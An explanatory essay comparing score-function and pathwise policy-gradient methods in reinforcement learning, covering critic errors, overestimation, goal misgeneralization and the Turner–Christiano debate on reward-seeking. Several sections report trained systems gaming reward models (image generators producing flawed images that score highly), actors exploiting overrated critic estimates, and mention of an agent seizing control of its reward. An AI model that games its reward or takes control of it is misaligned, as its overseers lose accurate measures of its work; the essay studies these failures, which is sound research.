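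The plain estimate is negative for every positive draw except 2, so half of all steps lower the mean when they should raise it. With the baseline, about 9% of steps lower it. The pathwise estimate lowers it in about 2% of steps, when the draw is above 2 and the action is already past the peak.

The gap in variance widens as the policy becomes less random. At σ = 0.1, the variance is about 32 for the score function with a matching baseline and 0.04 for the pathwise method. REINFORCE also uses a sampled return in place of Q(a). If returns for the same action have a variance of 1, this adds 1 to the score-function variance at σ = 1 and 100 at σ = 0.1.

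Voelcker and colleagues illustrated the same contrast with four bell curves that climbed a two-dimensional test function. One followed the score-function estimate, and the other three followed pathwise estimates through the true function, an accurate learned copy and an inaccurate one. All three pathwise runs had much less variance, even the one with the inaccurate copy, so low variance can make the steps consistent without making them correct.

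### What the equality rules out

The two updates differ most clearly at a = 2, the best possible action. After the robot takes it, REINFORCE with a baseline makes its largest push in the table toward repeating that action, whereas the pathwise update is zero because the critic is flat at its peak. At a = −1, a poor action, REINFORCE pushes away from the action taken, and the pathwise update pushes in the same direction because Q slopes upward there.

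"Training strengthens only what happened to be rewarded" describes a single REINFORCE sample fairly well, apart from the baseline, but describes a single pathwise step poorly. It does not distinguish the methods on average, because their average updates are the same. With small steps, a policy's path over thousands of updates mostly follows that average.

Because of this equality, someone who argues from REINFORCE's average update that it cannot make a policy pursue reward must say the same of a pathwise method that uses the same accurate Q. Someone who thinks the pathwise update aims the policy at Q, and that this is what matters, must accept that the score-function update does so too. An argument that treats the two differently has to rest on a feature that the equality doesn't cover.

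Noise in single steps may affect which of several good policies a training run settles on, since a noisy run can move from one basin to another. But nothing in the algebra suggests that the noise makes policies that pursue reward systematically more or less likely.

Low variance in each step also does not guarantee reliable training. *Deconstructing Actor-Critic* (Shah, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) reports more than 33,000 experiments on a control task based on a real drinking-water plant, where the policy chose the settings of a pump controller. Gaussian policies with pathwise gradients, a common default, were among the least reliable configurations across runs and tuning choices. Policies with bounded action distributions and adaptive update schedules were more reliable. The task had no sequence of states, so these results came only from the actor, the critic and their interaction.

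### Accurate values, wrong slopes

A critic's slope can be badly wrong where its values are nearly right. Take the Q from the worked example and subtract a small ripple:

Q̂(a) = −(a − 2)² − 0.1 sin(50a).

The ripple changes no value by more than 0.1, but its slope is −5 cos(50a), so the critic's slope at a = 0 goes from 4 to −1. A deterministic actor at 0 that follows this critic would lower its output, moving away from the best action.

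Averaging over the action noise corrects the slope. With σ = 1, the bell curve spans many ripples, their slopes cancel, and the average slope is 4 again. But the variance of the pathwise estimate rises from 4 to 16.5. Ripples twice as tall would raise it to 54, above the 42 or so of the score-function estimate with its baseline, so the pathwise estimate does not always have the lower variance.

From the equality, we can also see how much protection the noise gives. The average error in the slope equals the average of the value error times (a − μ)/σ². If the critic's values are everywhere within 0.1 of the truth, the average slope can be off by at most about 0.08/σ. This limit is 0.08 at σ = 1 but 8 at σ = 0.01, which gives no protection in this example because the average slope there is still about −0.4.

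The algorithms differ in how much noise they average over. In the actor objectives given in *DAMPER* (2026), TD3 differentiates the critic at the actor's exact output, whereas SAC differentiates it at a random sample from the policy. DDPG is like TD3 here, since its exploration noise does not change where it differentiates the critic.

### What happens to critics in practice

Whether real critics have such ripples is an empirical matter. D’Oro and Jaśkowski (2020), in *How to Learn a Useful Critic?*, pointed out that DDPG-style training fits the critic to values but uses only its slope. They proved a bound on the consequence:

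error in the policy gradient ≤ L/(1 − γ) · average error in the critic's slope,

where L measures how strongly the actor's output responds to its weights and γ is the discount. At a discount of 0.99, the factor 1/(1 − γ) is 100. The bound contains the slope error and not the value error, so driving down the value error does not by itself guarantee a good gradient.

They then measured slopes on a simulated pendulum. They fixed a randomly initialized actor, trained only its critic, and computed the true slope by differentiating the rewards along each trajectory through an exact model of the pendulum. They report that, in four runs, the critic trained on values "completely fails" to predict the slope. They also trained a critic with their method, MAGE (model-based action-gradient estimator), which learns a model of the environment, differentiates the critic's target through it, and trains the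 critic to match the resulting slope. That critic became steadily more accurate.

On standard simulated control tasks, MAGE learned at least as fast as its competitors over the first 100,000 steps. But TD3, whose critic is trained on values, also learns reasonable policies on such tasks, which D'Oro and Jaśkowski called surprising. An actor can evidently improve even if its critic's slopes were bad on one test. That test used a random policy that never changed, and an actor can make progress if the slope has roughly the right sign often enough, especially when the critic keeps learning from the actor's mistakes.

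In the published NeurIPS 2020 reviews of *How to Learn a Useful Critic?*, one reviewer noted that the critic got stuck in degenerate solutions when trained on slopes alone, so D'Oro and Jaśkowski had to add a penalty on the value error. This suggested to the reviewer that errors in both slope and value matter. Another reviewer asked them to make clear that the bound concerns pathwise gradients, and wrote that the error of a REINFORCE-like estimator would instead depend on the critic's value error.

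That contrast holds for a deterministic actor such as DDPG's. For a Gaussian policy with a shared critic, it doesn't hold on average, because the two estimates have the same mean and therefore the same mean error, so both limits apply to both methods. The methods still differ in how far a single sample can fall from that mean, and in whether the policy has enough noise for the value error to be the tighter limit.

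More recently, Schramm, Perrin-Gilbert and Carpentier (2025) measured the gap in *First-order Sobolev Reinforcement Learning*. They used a one-dimensional problem with an exact solution, so that they could compare a learned critic with the true Q and its true slope. The action sets the next state directly, and the reward favours small moves and, more weakly, large actions. They trained one neural network on values only and another on both values and slopes, each with five random seeds.

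| Training of the neural critic | Mean squared error in Q | Mean squared error in the slope | Policy error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Values only | 0.0445 | 0.433 | 0.0167 |
| Values and slopes | 0.0125 | 0.0214 | 0.00135 |

The value-trained critic's slope error is about ten times its value error, but the two have different units and the ratio depends on the scale of the actions. Comparing the rows is more informative. Training on slopes cut the value error by a factor of about 3.6 and the slope error by a factor of about 20. The policy in this test chose the action with the highest estimate instead of following the critic's gradient, so the last column does not measure what an actor like DDPG's would have lost.

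Schramm and colleagues then tried the method with SAC on a simulated four-legged robot. The critic trained on slopes gave faster and smoother learning early on, but overall returns were comparable. SAC's action noise may explain part of this, since it averages out fine ripples anyway, but they did not test this.

*Distributional value gradients for stochastic environments* (Debes and Tuytelaars, 2026) reports that methods such as MAGE, which train the critic to match a slope, struggle in noisy environments because the slope is then random too. Debes and Tuytelaars instead train the critic to predict a distribution of returns and slopes. Their proof that repeated updates converge assumes that the discount, multiplied by a measure of how sharply the environment and policy respond to small changes, is below 1. When that measure is large, as it might be in a collision, the only remedy they see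 is a shorter horizon.

Na and Lee, by contrast, avoid the critic's slope altogether. They trained DDPG on a one-state task where an action between −1 and 1 earns a reward of 1 only if it falls in a narrow band around 0.5. The resulting critic had irregular bumps across the action range, and its slopes were noisy. Their own algorithm trains the critic on targets that average over action noise, then updates the actor from the critic's values at randomly perturbed actions. It was competitive with DDPG on ordinary benchmarks and clearly better on most versions where they cut the reward into discrete steps.

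The equality requires an accurate shared Q, and these measurements show that Q is often inaccurate in the respect that matters most to a deterministic actor. How these errors affect the behaviour the actor finally learns is a separate question from how large they are.

### States from earlier policies

DDPG, TD3 and SAC average the actor's step over replayed states instead of the states that the current policy visits. Even with a perfect critic, this can change the direction of a step. Suppose one weight in the robot's actor affects its reach for both nearby and distant cans. Raising the weight lowers the expected return by 0.2 per unit for nearby cans and raises it by 1 per unit for distant ones. If the current policy meets nearby cans 90% of the time, the average effect is 0.9 × (−0.2) + 0.1 × 1 = −0.08, and the weight should fall. If the buffer holds equal numbers of each, the average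 is 0.4, and the weight rises. The conflict disappears if the actor can set its reach separately for each kind of can, because improving one reach then doesn't worsen the other.

Training on replayed states depends more on having a learned Q than on using the pathwise estimator. Shah and colleagues explain that an actor update that uses a sampled reward is tied to the action that earned it, while one that uses only a learned Q is not. A score-function method with a learned Q could therefore train on the same buffer, and its average step on those states would also equal the pathwise one. PPO relies on returns it has just collected, so it reuses a batch only briefly and corrects for how far the policy has moved since. Voelcker and colleagues found that such corrections greatly increased the variance of the score-function estimate, although clipping them prevented the most severe instability.

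### The missing discount

Even without a replay buffer, the usual update is not quite the gradient of the expected return. The discounted objective gives less weight to later rewards, so its exact gradient also gives less weight to later decisions in an episode. Most implementations weight early and late decisions equally.

Nota and Thomas proved in *Is the Policy Gradient a Gradient?* (2020) that the resulting update is not the gradient of any function. For any smooth function and any two directions, the rate at which the slope in the first direction changes along the second must equal the rate at which the slope in the second changes along the first. Nota and Thomas constructed a small problem with two decisions in a row where these rates differ for the update.

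The same thing happens with the robot. At a junction, it turns toward a can with probability p. If it does, it grabs the can one step later with probability q and gets a reward of 1. With a discount of 0.9, the expected return is 0.9pq, and its derivatives are 0.9q with respect to p and 0.9p with respect to q. The usual update keeps the 0.9q but replaces 0.9p with p, because it leaves out the discount on the later decision.

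The usual update's two numbers can't be the slopes of any landscape, because a walk around a closed loop on a landscape ends at the height where it began. One loop starts at p = 0 and q = 0, raises p to 1, raises q to 1, lowers p to 0 and then lowers q to 0. The exact slopes give climbs of 0, 0.9, −0.9 and 0, which add up to zero. The usual update gives 0, 1, −0.9 and 0, for a net climb of 0.1.

The error is small here, but Nota and Thomas also built a case where the usual update leads to the lowest possible return, with or without discounting. The policy has a single parameter, so it must behave the same way in every state. One action earns 1 immediately and, if the agent keeps choosing it, leads to a reward of 100. The update makes the policy always choose the other action, because it ignores how changing the policy alters the states the agent reaches. They used a discount of 0 for simplicity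 and say similar examples exist for values such as 0.99.

Both kinds of update have this problem. Nota and Thomas checked the eight policy-gradient algorithms in a popular software library, including PPO, DDPG, TD3 and SAC, and all eight left out the discount. Only one of the eight original papers mentioned that this biases the gradient. According to the SAC paper, such updates optimize average reward instead, but Nota and Thomas's theorem contradicts this. Voelcker and colleagues acknowledge that REPPO also omits the discount and call this a common approximation. Nota and Thomas concede that the update works well in practice and leave open the question of why.

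Strictly speaking, neither PPO nor DDPG trains a policy toward a single fixed quantity over a whole run. Each DDPG actor step follows the gradient of the critic's average estimate over the buffered states, taken as a function of the actor's weights with the critic and the buffer held fixed. Both change before the next step, so that step follows the gradient of a different function.

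## Whether the actor is trained toward the critic's output or toward reward

Each DDPG step trains the actor toward the critic's estimate of return. But the program keeps refitting the critic to recorded rewards, so a whole run trains the actor toward return, though only as closely as the critic tracks return.

Two changes to the robot's training program show the difference. If the designer switches off the critic's updates halfway through, the actor keeps training until it outputs the actions that the frozen critic rates highest, and later changes to the reward don't affect it. Now suppose the critic's updates stay on and the designer reverses the reward, so that the robot gets 1 for leaving a can on the floor. A REINFORCE program would respond at its next update. In DDPG the critic's slopes reverse only gradually, and the actor changes only as they do, because the buffer still holds records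 with the old reward.

### The gap between the estimate and the return

Wen, Kumar and colleagues (2021), in *Characterizing the Gap Between Actor-Critic and Policy Gradient*, worked out how far apart the two targets are. Their result uses the critic's residual,

δ(s, a) = r + γ · Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a),

averaged over what can happen next. The residual is the amount by which the critic's estimate falls short of the reward plus the discounted estimate one step later. Leaving out a constant factor, they show that

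expected return = critic's estimate at the start + discounted sum of the residuals along the way.

For example, when the can-carrying robot holds the can at the bin, it succeeds eight times in ten, so the true value there is 0.8. Suppose the critic's estimate is 0.9. With a discount of 0.9, its estimate for the earlier grab is fitted to 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81. The residual at the grab is then zero, so the estimate looks consistent. The residual at the bin is on average 0.8 − 0.9 = −0.1, and adding it, discounted, to the estimate at the grab gives the true value there, 0.81 − 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.72. The critic's error at the bin has spread to the grab, and only the reward at the bin can reveal it.

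If the residuals are zero everywhere, the estimate equals the return and the two targets coincide. Otherwise, the usual actor update omits part of the true gradient, because it doesn't account for how a change in the policy affects how often the robot meets large residuals. The missing part would push the policy toward actions that the critic underestimates and away from those it overestimates. The score-function estimator also omits this part if it uses the same critic, because the result concerns the average update.

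Wen and colleagues tried to restore the missing part of the gradient by training a second critic, which treats the first critic's residual as a reward, and adding its gradient to the actor's update. In a small grid world with four rooms, the corrected method learned fastest. One of the ordinary versions reached a similar final return but needed more than 150,000 extra environment steps. The sum of the two critics' estimates was also closer to the true return than the first critic's estimate alone. On three continuous control tasks, the correction made SAC learn faster. Plain SAC also improved when it made ten critic updates per actor update instead of one. Both changes bring the actor's target closer to return.

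### Actor and critic as leader and follower

The same paper treats training as a Stackelberg game, in which a leader moves first and a follower responds. The actor leads by choosing a policy, and the critic follows by fitting its estimates to that policy. Wen and colleagues prove that if the actor's gradient takes the critic's response into account, it is the true gradient of the expected return.

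Suppose the critic correctly rates grabbing the can at 0.72 but rates passing by at 0.8, although passing earns nothing. An ordinary actor step makes passing more likely. The leader's gradient includes the residual for passing, 0 − 0.8, which cancels the critic's error. This leaves 0.72 for grabbing and 0 for passing, so the step favours grabbing. The leader gains nothing from an inflated estimate, because refitting the critic would remove it.

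The proof assumes that the critic is a table with a separate entry for every state and action, that its training data come from the current policy, and that the policy gives every action a nonzero probability. Neural-network critics with replay buffers don't meet these conditions. When Wen and colleagues built the leader's gradient into SAC, the modified algorithm performed about as well as ordinary SAC. They also note that their sampled version of the gradient is biased.

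In DDPG, TD3 and SAC, by contrast, each actor step uses the critic's estimate as if it were accurate, and any correction comes from later refits of the critic. In the theorem, "taking the critic's response into account" refers to a calculation in the training program, so the policy itself doesn't need a model of the critic.

### How actors exploit critic error

An actor that relies on its critic's estimates tends to choose actions whose estimates are too high. Suppose ten actions are each worth 0.5, and the critic's estimates have random errors with a standard deviation of 0.1. Each estimate is right on average, but the highest of the ten averages about 0.65. An actor that always picks the highest-rated action will therefore get less, on average, than the critic predicts.

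Fujimoto and colleagues proved in their 2018 TD3 paper that an actor has the same problem even when it moves by small steps instead of searching for the maximum. They compare two actors that start from the same weights and take one small step of equal length, one along the critic's slope and the other along the slope of the true Q. The critic rates the first actor at least as highly as the second, but the second actor's true value is at least as high as the first's. So if the critic doesn't underrate the second actor on average, it must overrate the first, which is the one that training produces.

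They also measured the effect while DDPG learned to move simulated one-legged and two-legged robots. At intervals over a million steps, they averaged the critic's estimates over 10,000 states. For comparison, they ran the current policy for 1,000 episodes from states in the replay buffer and averaged the discounted returns. The estimates were clearly too high on both tasks. Taking the smaller of two critics' estimates, as TD3 does, greatly reduced the overestimation.

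Fujimoto and colleagues also tested the one-legged robot without the slow-moving copies that keep the critic's targets steady. With a fixed policy, the estimates became more volatile but still settled. When the actor was also learning from the critic's current estimates, the estimates diverged. The actor learns to choose actions that the critic overvalues, and those actions are then used to compute the critic's next target.

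How much this harms the final policy varies by task. Removing the smaller-of-two rule from TD3 cut the average return over ten runs from 4,185 to 850 on a four-legged robot and from 3,305 to 1,837 on a one-legged robot. On a running task called HalfCheetah, the return rose slightly, from 9,533 to 9,793. Fujimoto and colleagues accept that their rule may make estimates too low, but they consider this much less harmful than estimates that are too high, because the actor avoids underrated actions and so doesn't spread the error. However, the robot may then rarely try a good action that the critic underrates.

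*Adaptive Ensemble Aggregation for Actor-Critics* (2025) describes policies that overexploit regions where the critic wrongly predicts high values. *Stochastic Actor-Critic* (2026) traces this overestimation to uncertainty in the targets that the critic learns from. It proves an upper limit on the overestimation, assuming that extreme errors are about as rare as under a bell curve. It also shows that lowering the targets prevents overestimation if the penalty grows with the uncertainty and is large enough. *Gauging, Measuring, and Controlling Critic Complexity in Actor-Critic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes how an overly complex critic may develop sharp artifacts in the function it learns, and the actor may then "optimize against a distorted objective". The paper measures and controls this complexity during training, and finds that its relation to performance depends on the task.

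When the actor exploits an error in the critic, it can also expose that error, as when the robot tries an overrated reach and knocks the can over. The critic needs new experience like this to correct the error. If the program trains only on a fixed set of old records, the actor can settle on an overrated action that the robot never tests.

### What an actor and its critic each learned

Besides overestimating value, a critic can tie its predictions to the wrong thing, and the actor might learn the same mistake. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) compared the actor and critic of an agent trained with PPO.

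The agent plays CoinRun, a video game in which it runs from left to right past obstacles and enemies to reach a coin. Its only reward is 10 for reaching the coin. In training, the coin was always at the right end of the level, next to a wall. When Langosco and colleagues put the coin in random places, the agent generally ignored it and ran competently to the end.

They then recorded the critic's estimates for 950 images from different stages of the levels, with and without a coin in view. The estimates were much higher at the end of the level than elsewhere, and the coin made no discernible difference, so the critic had learned to associate reward with the end of the level.

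To compare the critic with the actor, Langosco and colleagues let the agent pass through the end wall. The critic's estimate was highest just before the wall, where the coin used to be. An actor that matched the critic would have stopped there or come back, but the agent ran through the wall and kept going right all 114 times it got there. They conclude that the actor had learned to move right, while the critic had learned to value being at the wall.

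This split is unsurprising because PPO's critic gives the actor no gradient to follow toward the wall. During training, running right brought the agent closer to both the coin and the wall, and the episode ended at the coin, so the agent never had to choose between staying at the wall and going past it.

A pathwise actor should follow its critic more closely than a PPO actor does. In PPO, rewards from fresh experience can outweigh a critic's mistake, but DDPG trains its actor only on the critic's slope. Repeated updates on a replayed state move the actor's action toward a peak in the critic's estimate, even if that peak is in the wrong place, as far as weights shared with other states allow.

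This argument covers only states like those in the buffer. After training, the actor chooses actions without using the critic, so the two networks can generalize differently in situations that neither was trained on, such as the far side of the wall. A direct test would train SAC on a similar game with continuous controls and check whether the agent stops where Q is highest. Langosco and colleagues trained no pathwise agent on the game, so the closer match remains a prediction.

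Their work also shows that refitting to reward can correct such mistakes only if the coin and the wall are apart in some training levels. When they placed the coin at random in just 2% of the levels, the agents became much better at going for the coin. A DDPG critic would also depend on such levels.

### When the score is a known reward model

Some image generators are trained by a pathwise update without a critic. The generator turns random noise into a picture over many steps, and a reward model scores the picture, for instance by predicting how much people would like it. *Directly Fine-Tuning Diffusion Models on Differentiable Rewards* (Clark, Vicol and colleagues, 2023) introduces DRaFT, which trains the generator by passing the gradient of this score back through the whole generation process into the generator's weights. A version that takes less compute passes the gradient back through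 only the last few steps.

In the terms used for the robot, the prompt is the state, the picture is the action and the generator is the actor. The reward is the reward model's score, so the generator is trained toward reward both at each step and over the whole run. The problem is that the score doesn't fully match what people want. DDPG keeps refitting its critic to recorded rewards, but a frozen reward model has the same errors throughout the run.

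Ba, Zhang and colleagues (2026) showed what this can lead to in *Pareto-Guided Optimal Transport for Multi-Reward Alignment*. They trained a generator for 400 steps on a single score, CLIP, which rates how well a picture matches its prompt. They also tracked three scores not used for training. ICT is another measure of the match, and HPS and HP predict which pictures people prefer. The table shows how far each score moved from the original generator's and how often each scorer picked the picture that people preferred in two datasets.

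| Scorer | Agreement with human choices | Change after 200 steps | After 300 | After 400 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP (used for training) | 60.3% | +3.40% | +6.56% | +7.27% |
| ICT | 87.6% | +0.26% | +4.45% | +6.16% |
| HPS | 72.9% | −0.08% | −2.58% | −2.78% |
| HP | 88.5% | −0.05% | −1.00% | −4.38% |

In the first 200 steps, CLIP rose while the other scores barely fell. In the last 100 steps, CLIP rose by less than one percentage point while HP fell by more than three. This fits a generator that first makes real improvements and then finds changes that mainly raise the score it is trained on. But the two scores closest to human judgement moved in opposite directions, so it is unclear whether people would like the later pictures less.

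Ba and colleagues argue that such training goes wrong because it uses one target for all prompts, although some prompts allow much higher scores than others. Their formula subtracts the score from a constant, and the constant has no effect on the gradient. In practice, training keeps pushing for a higher score on every prompt, even where the picture is already as good as it can get. Their method instead targets the best combinations of scores found for each prompt. It won nearly 80% of comparisons in a human evaluation.

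*DiT-Air* (2025) describes an image generator tuned by backpropagating the gradient of HPSv2, a human-preference score, through half of the 50 generation steps. The training used the 2,000 prompts on which the generator scored lowest. HPSv2 occasionally gave very high scores to poor-quality images, and the developers stopped training early to limit this.

A generator can also exploit a reward model without receiving its gradient. In *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning*, Hong, Kao and colleagues (2026) trained the image model Janus-Pro by reinforcement learning on the scores alone. Under every reward they tried, the images showed flaws such as distorted tennis rackets and duplicated limbs. They also assembled 202 pairs, each with a flawed and an unflawed image for the same prompt. HPS scored the flawed image higher in 94 pairs, so it did little better than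 chance on such flaws.

Hong and colleagues cite an earlier hypothesis that gradient-based methods are more prone to over-optimization because they use the reward's gradient directly. *Diffusion Fine-Tuning via Reparameterized Policy Gradient of the Soft Q-Function* (2025) describes both approaches as highly prone to it. Where the two approaches have equal average updates, using the gradient can't be the root cause of over-optimization. It could still matter when the generator adds little noise, because small variations in the score then don't average out.

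Developers can also penalize the generator for drifting from its original version. According to *VARD* (2025), models trained without such a penalty tend to produce low-fidelity images as the reward rises. The penalty changes what the generator is trained toward, much as SAC's entropy bonus does for a robot.

### Steps toward reward

Even a perfect critic's estimate differs from reward. It assigns a value of 0.72 to grabbing the can, although the grab itself gives no reward. A pathwise actor is therefore trained toward steps that lead to reward as well as toward reward itself. One might worry that it will get stuck on those steps.

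*Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) shows when this can happen. Its three-state example fits the robot well. The robot waits for a can, and one turns up about once every 100 steps. Holding a can gives a reward of −1 per step. Delivering it gives 100, and the robot then has to wait again. A robot that always delivers gets 99 in each cycle of about 102 steps, or 0.97 per step. One that holds a can forever gets −1 per step, the worst possible result.

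Now suppose the designer's reward mistakenly pays 5 for each step of holding, because holding a can usually leads to a delivery. Holding forever then earns 5 per step, while delivering earns about 1.03, so a policy that maximizes the mistaken reward never delivers. Marklund and colleagues prove that in such a setting, mixing even a little value into the reward can make the optimal policy never deliver, provided the final reward is large and the wait is long enough.

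Training an actor through a critic doesn't cause this by itself. The mistaken reward adds up because the agent receives it at every step it holds the can. A critic's estimate already includes future reward, and the actor's update compares estimates for different actions without adding them up over time. With the correct reward and a discount of 0.99, an accurate critic's estimate is about 191 for delivering the can now and about 188 for holding it one step longer, so the critic's slope favours delivery.

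The danger arises earlier, when the reward used to train the critic already includes anticipated reward. Marklund and colleagues argue that this is common when a reward model learns from human choices. Someone comparing two short clips may prefer the one where the robot holds a can because they expect the robot to deliver it. Standard methods treat that preference as evidence of immediate reward. Given enough data, if people choose between single steps and their choices depend on anticipated reward in this way, the learned reward equals the value function plus a constant. An accurate critic trained on this reward would steer the actor toward holding the can.

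They find a real case in an earlier experiment on the video game Montezuma's Revenge. The agent had to climb a ladder on its way to a key, and the learned reward rose as it climbed. The agent went to the top rung and stayed there.

A policy can also overvalue steps toward reward when the reward itself is correct. Langosco and colleagues trained a PPO agent in mazes where it collected keys to open chests and was rewarded only for opening chests. Chests outnumbered keys two to one in training, so every key was useful. In the test mazes the ratio was reversed, but the agent still went out of its way to collect every key before opening the last chest, which delayed its reward without increasing it. Sometimes it spent the rest of the episode trying to reach the on-screen display of keys it had already collected.

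## Whether being trained on a score makes a policy pursue it

Langosco and colleagues rewarded their maze agent for opening chests, but it went out of its way to collect keys. Many people expect a policy to pursue what it was rewarded for. One reader of Turner's 2022 essay reasoned that a model trained by gradient ascent ends up with a high value of the reward function, so in that sense it does optimize for reward. Another wrote that reinforcement learning agents must optimize reward by definition, because people program them to. Both readers infer a claim about the trained policy from a true statement about the training program.

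DDPG trains the actor at each step to raise the critic's estimate, and it keeps refitting the critic to reward. This description is roughly right for states in the replay buffer, but we need a further argument to conclude that the trained actor pursues the critic's estimate, or that it eventually pursues reward. The pathwise update might provide a basis for that argument, because it passes the slope of the critic's estimate directly into the actor's weights.

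### Optimized for a score, or optimal for it

In the discussion under *Many arguments for AI x-risk are wrong*, Lawrence Chan, an AI safety researcher, described two confusions that lead people to infer that a policy pursues the score it was trained on. People mistake the objective used to adjust a policy during training for the rule by which the policy chooses its actions. They also take "optimized for X" to mean "optimal for X". A policy is optimized for X if training has pushed it toward getting more X, but it is optimal for X only if no other policy gets more X.

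Chan thinks Bostrom confused "optimized" with "optimal" when he wrote about wireheading. An agent gets more reward by seizing control of it than by doing its task, so the optimal policy must collect at least as much as seizing control would bring. But training may never produce the optimal policy. Chan accepts that reasoning about the best possible policy is sometimes useful. He recalls that people studied optimal agents partly because such agents are easier to reason about, and partly because people expected powerful future systems to be more like optimal agents than like the systems of the time. Turner considers the focus on optimal policies a holdover from an era when programs kept a table of values for tiny problems and could find the best policy.

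The robot arm from the DDPG example can show how the ideas differ. Its actor multiplies the can's position z by one weight to get the reach and by another to get the grip. At z = 0.5, the critic's estimate peaked at a reach of 0.7 m and a grip of 0.3. If the program trains only on that state, the weights settle at 1.4 and 0.6, which maximize the critic's estimate there. With the can at z = 1, the actor then reaches 1.4 m, even if the critic's estimate for that state peaks at 1 m.

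If the buffer holds both states equally often and the critic's peaks are equally sharp, the reach weight settles at 1.08, so the robot reaches 0.54 m for one can and 1.08 m for the other. Training optimized this actor for the critic's estimate in both states, but one weight can't fit both, so its reach is optimal in neither.

In all these cases, the actor consists of two multiplications and doesn't compare possible actions by how the critic would rate them. A large network could do something like that internally, and the question for Turner's prediction is whether pathwise training makes this more likely.

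### Christiano's argument from selection

Paul Christiano, who helped develop the training of AI systems from human feedback, replied to Turner's essay that reward-seeking policies are likely. He argued that once a system understands the world well, a policy that picks whatever it expects to lead to reward will tend to outscore one that tries to complete the task, so he expects gradient descent to find the reward-seeking policy over time. He acknowledged that this isn't a theorem and that gradient descent can fail to find the best policy. But if one model has a lower loss than another, he considers that a strong reason to expect training to produce it.

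He also asked why, on Turner's account, the language model GPT-3 would start computing what words mean when it could keep relying on statistical associations between them. If gradient descent only strengthened computations a network already performed, it is hard to see how GPT-3 would begin to do this. Turner conceded that a reader of his essay might wonder how training teaches a network anything, since the network starts with random weights. Turner later cited reasons like this one for dropping the slogan about antecedent computations.

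He did not accept the main argument. In his view, a lower loss may explain why an outcome should happen, but it doesn't describe what causes it. He also argued that selecting for reward selects equally for whatever goes along with it. If an agent gets reward only at a goal, and that goal is the only red object in the room, training selects just as strongly for reaching red objects. Evolution selected for inclusive genetic fitness (roughly, passing on copies of one's genes) and produced people who mostly want other things. Christiano answered that people do have a fairly strong desire for fit grandchildren, and that further selection would strengthen it.

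Turner replied to the GPT-3 example, in part, "Supervised learning provides exact gradients towards the desired output, unlike RL." He meant that a language model's training program has the actual next word and can compute the change that makes it more likely, whereas a REINFORCE program has only the action it took and a measure of how well things went.

Neither of them was discussing DDPG, but its updates are closer to the supervised case. In supervised learning with a squared error, the program pushes the network's output toward a target. The DDPG step has exactly this form if the target is the current action plus the critic's slope:

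a* = μ(s) + ∇ₐQ(s, a), evaluated at a = μ(s).

If the program holds the target a* fixed and takes a gradient step on ½(μ(s) − a*)², the actor's weights change by α · ∇μ(s) · ∇ₐQ, which is the DDPG update. In the robot's first training step, the action was a reach of 0.5 m and a grip of 0.4, and the slopes of Q were 0.4 and −0.1. Adding the slopes to the action gives a target reach of 0.9 m and a target grip of 0.3. A regression step toward this target with a step size of 0.5 raises the first weight by 0.1 and lowers the second by 0.025, as the DDPG step did.

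So if someone accepts Christiano's argument for language models but rejects it for REINFORCE because of the noise in sampled actions, they have less reason to reject it for DDPG. But two things limit how much this supports his conclusion.

A lower actor loss in DDPG guarantees only that the critic rates the actor's actions more highly, because the loss is the negative of the critic's estimate, averaged over the replay buffer. Turner told Christiano that "finding policies that achieve a lot of reward" describes plain policy gradients but not DQN, a Q-learning method for choosing among a few actions. The loss in DQN depends on the replay buffer, which depends on the policy, which depends on earlier updates. DDPG's critic learns in much the same way, so the estimate its actor is trained to maximize also changes as the actor learns.

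A score-function update with the same accurate critic has the same average as an update through the critic's gradient, so the latter's lower variance doesn't change which policies the average update leads toward.

Lower variance matters most when seeking reward helps only slightly. A participant in the same thread pointed out that a system trained on human feedback can almost always do slightly better by working out which action will be rated highest. Suppose raters give the robot 0.01 more when it sets the can down with a flourish. With the chances of success from the can example, the returns from grabbing have a standard deviation of 0.36, so it takes about 1,300 attempts to reduce the standard error of their average to 0.01.

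REINFORCE passes all of that noise into the actor. In DDPG, the critic can average over stored attempts and similar actions, and once it has learned the bonus, the bonus affects every actor update. But a critic that is off by 0.1 in places could easily miss a difference of 0.01. Another participant answered that a small, consistent advantage might not decide the outcome, since regularization (pressure toward certain solutions, such as simple ones) can favour a policy that scores slightly lower.

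### The same actions for different reasons

Even with a perfect critic, Q(s, a) and its exact gradient with respect to the action depend only on the state and the action. Two actors that output the same action in the same state therefore receive the same signal from the critic, whatever computation led to that action.

A participant in the Christiano thread called this an identifiability gap, meaning the training data can't settle which of several explanations is right. Many kinds of thinking are compatible with the same reward. Training reinforces a computation that earns reward as a side effect of doing the task as much as one that acts to earn reward. We therefore need a further reason to expect the agent to choose reward without the task.

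Suppose farther cans earn more reward, and a screen on the wall always shows the reward on offer. In training, this number always equals z, the can's position. One actor sets its reach by the can's position, with a weight of 1 on the position and 0 on the screen. A second actor has these weights reversed, so it sets its reach by the reward on offer. At z = 0.5, both reach 0.5 m.

If the critic's estimate still peaks at 0.7 m, both actors get a slope of 0.4. Both inputs are 0.5, so with the same step size as before, one update adds 0.1 to each weight in both actors. When training has brought both to 0.7 m, the actor that relies on position has weights of 1.2 and 0.2, and the actor that relies on the screen has 0.2 and 1.2. The difference between their weights has not changed, and more training on such states won't change it. If someone then turns off the screen, so that it reads 0, the robot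 that relies on position reaches 0.6 m for the can and the one that relies on the screen reaches 0.1 m.

Christiano's argument works when training includes states where position doesn't predict reward. Suppose the screen sometimes reads 0 during training, deliveries then earn nothing, and reaching carries a small energy penalty. In those states, an accurate critic's slope points toward a shorter reach. The actor that follows the screen already makes a shorter reach, so training has to change only the actor that follows position. Training would push both actors toward following the reward on offer, and REINFORCE would do the same.

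These actors are simple enough that the same signal changes their weights by the same amount. In a deep network, the change in each weight also depends on what the network already computes. Turner used this to explain why he expects an agent to develop ideas about the maze it is in. An update that makes "turn right" likelier when the exit is on the right, but not when a wall is there, has to use something that distinguishes exits from walls. The network doesn't similarly need to represent the number in a computer's memory that triggers the update. The pathwise update doesn't change this, because it only passes a better signal into the same network.

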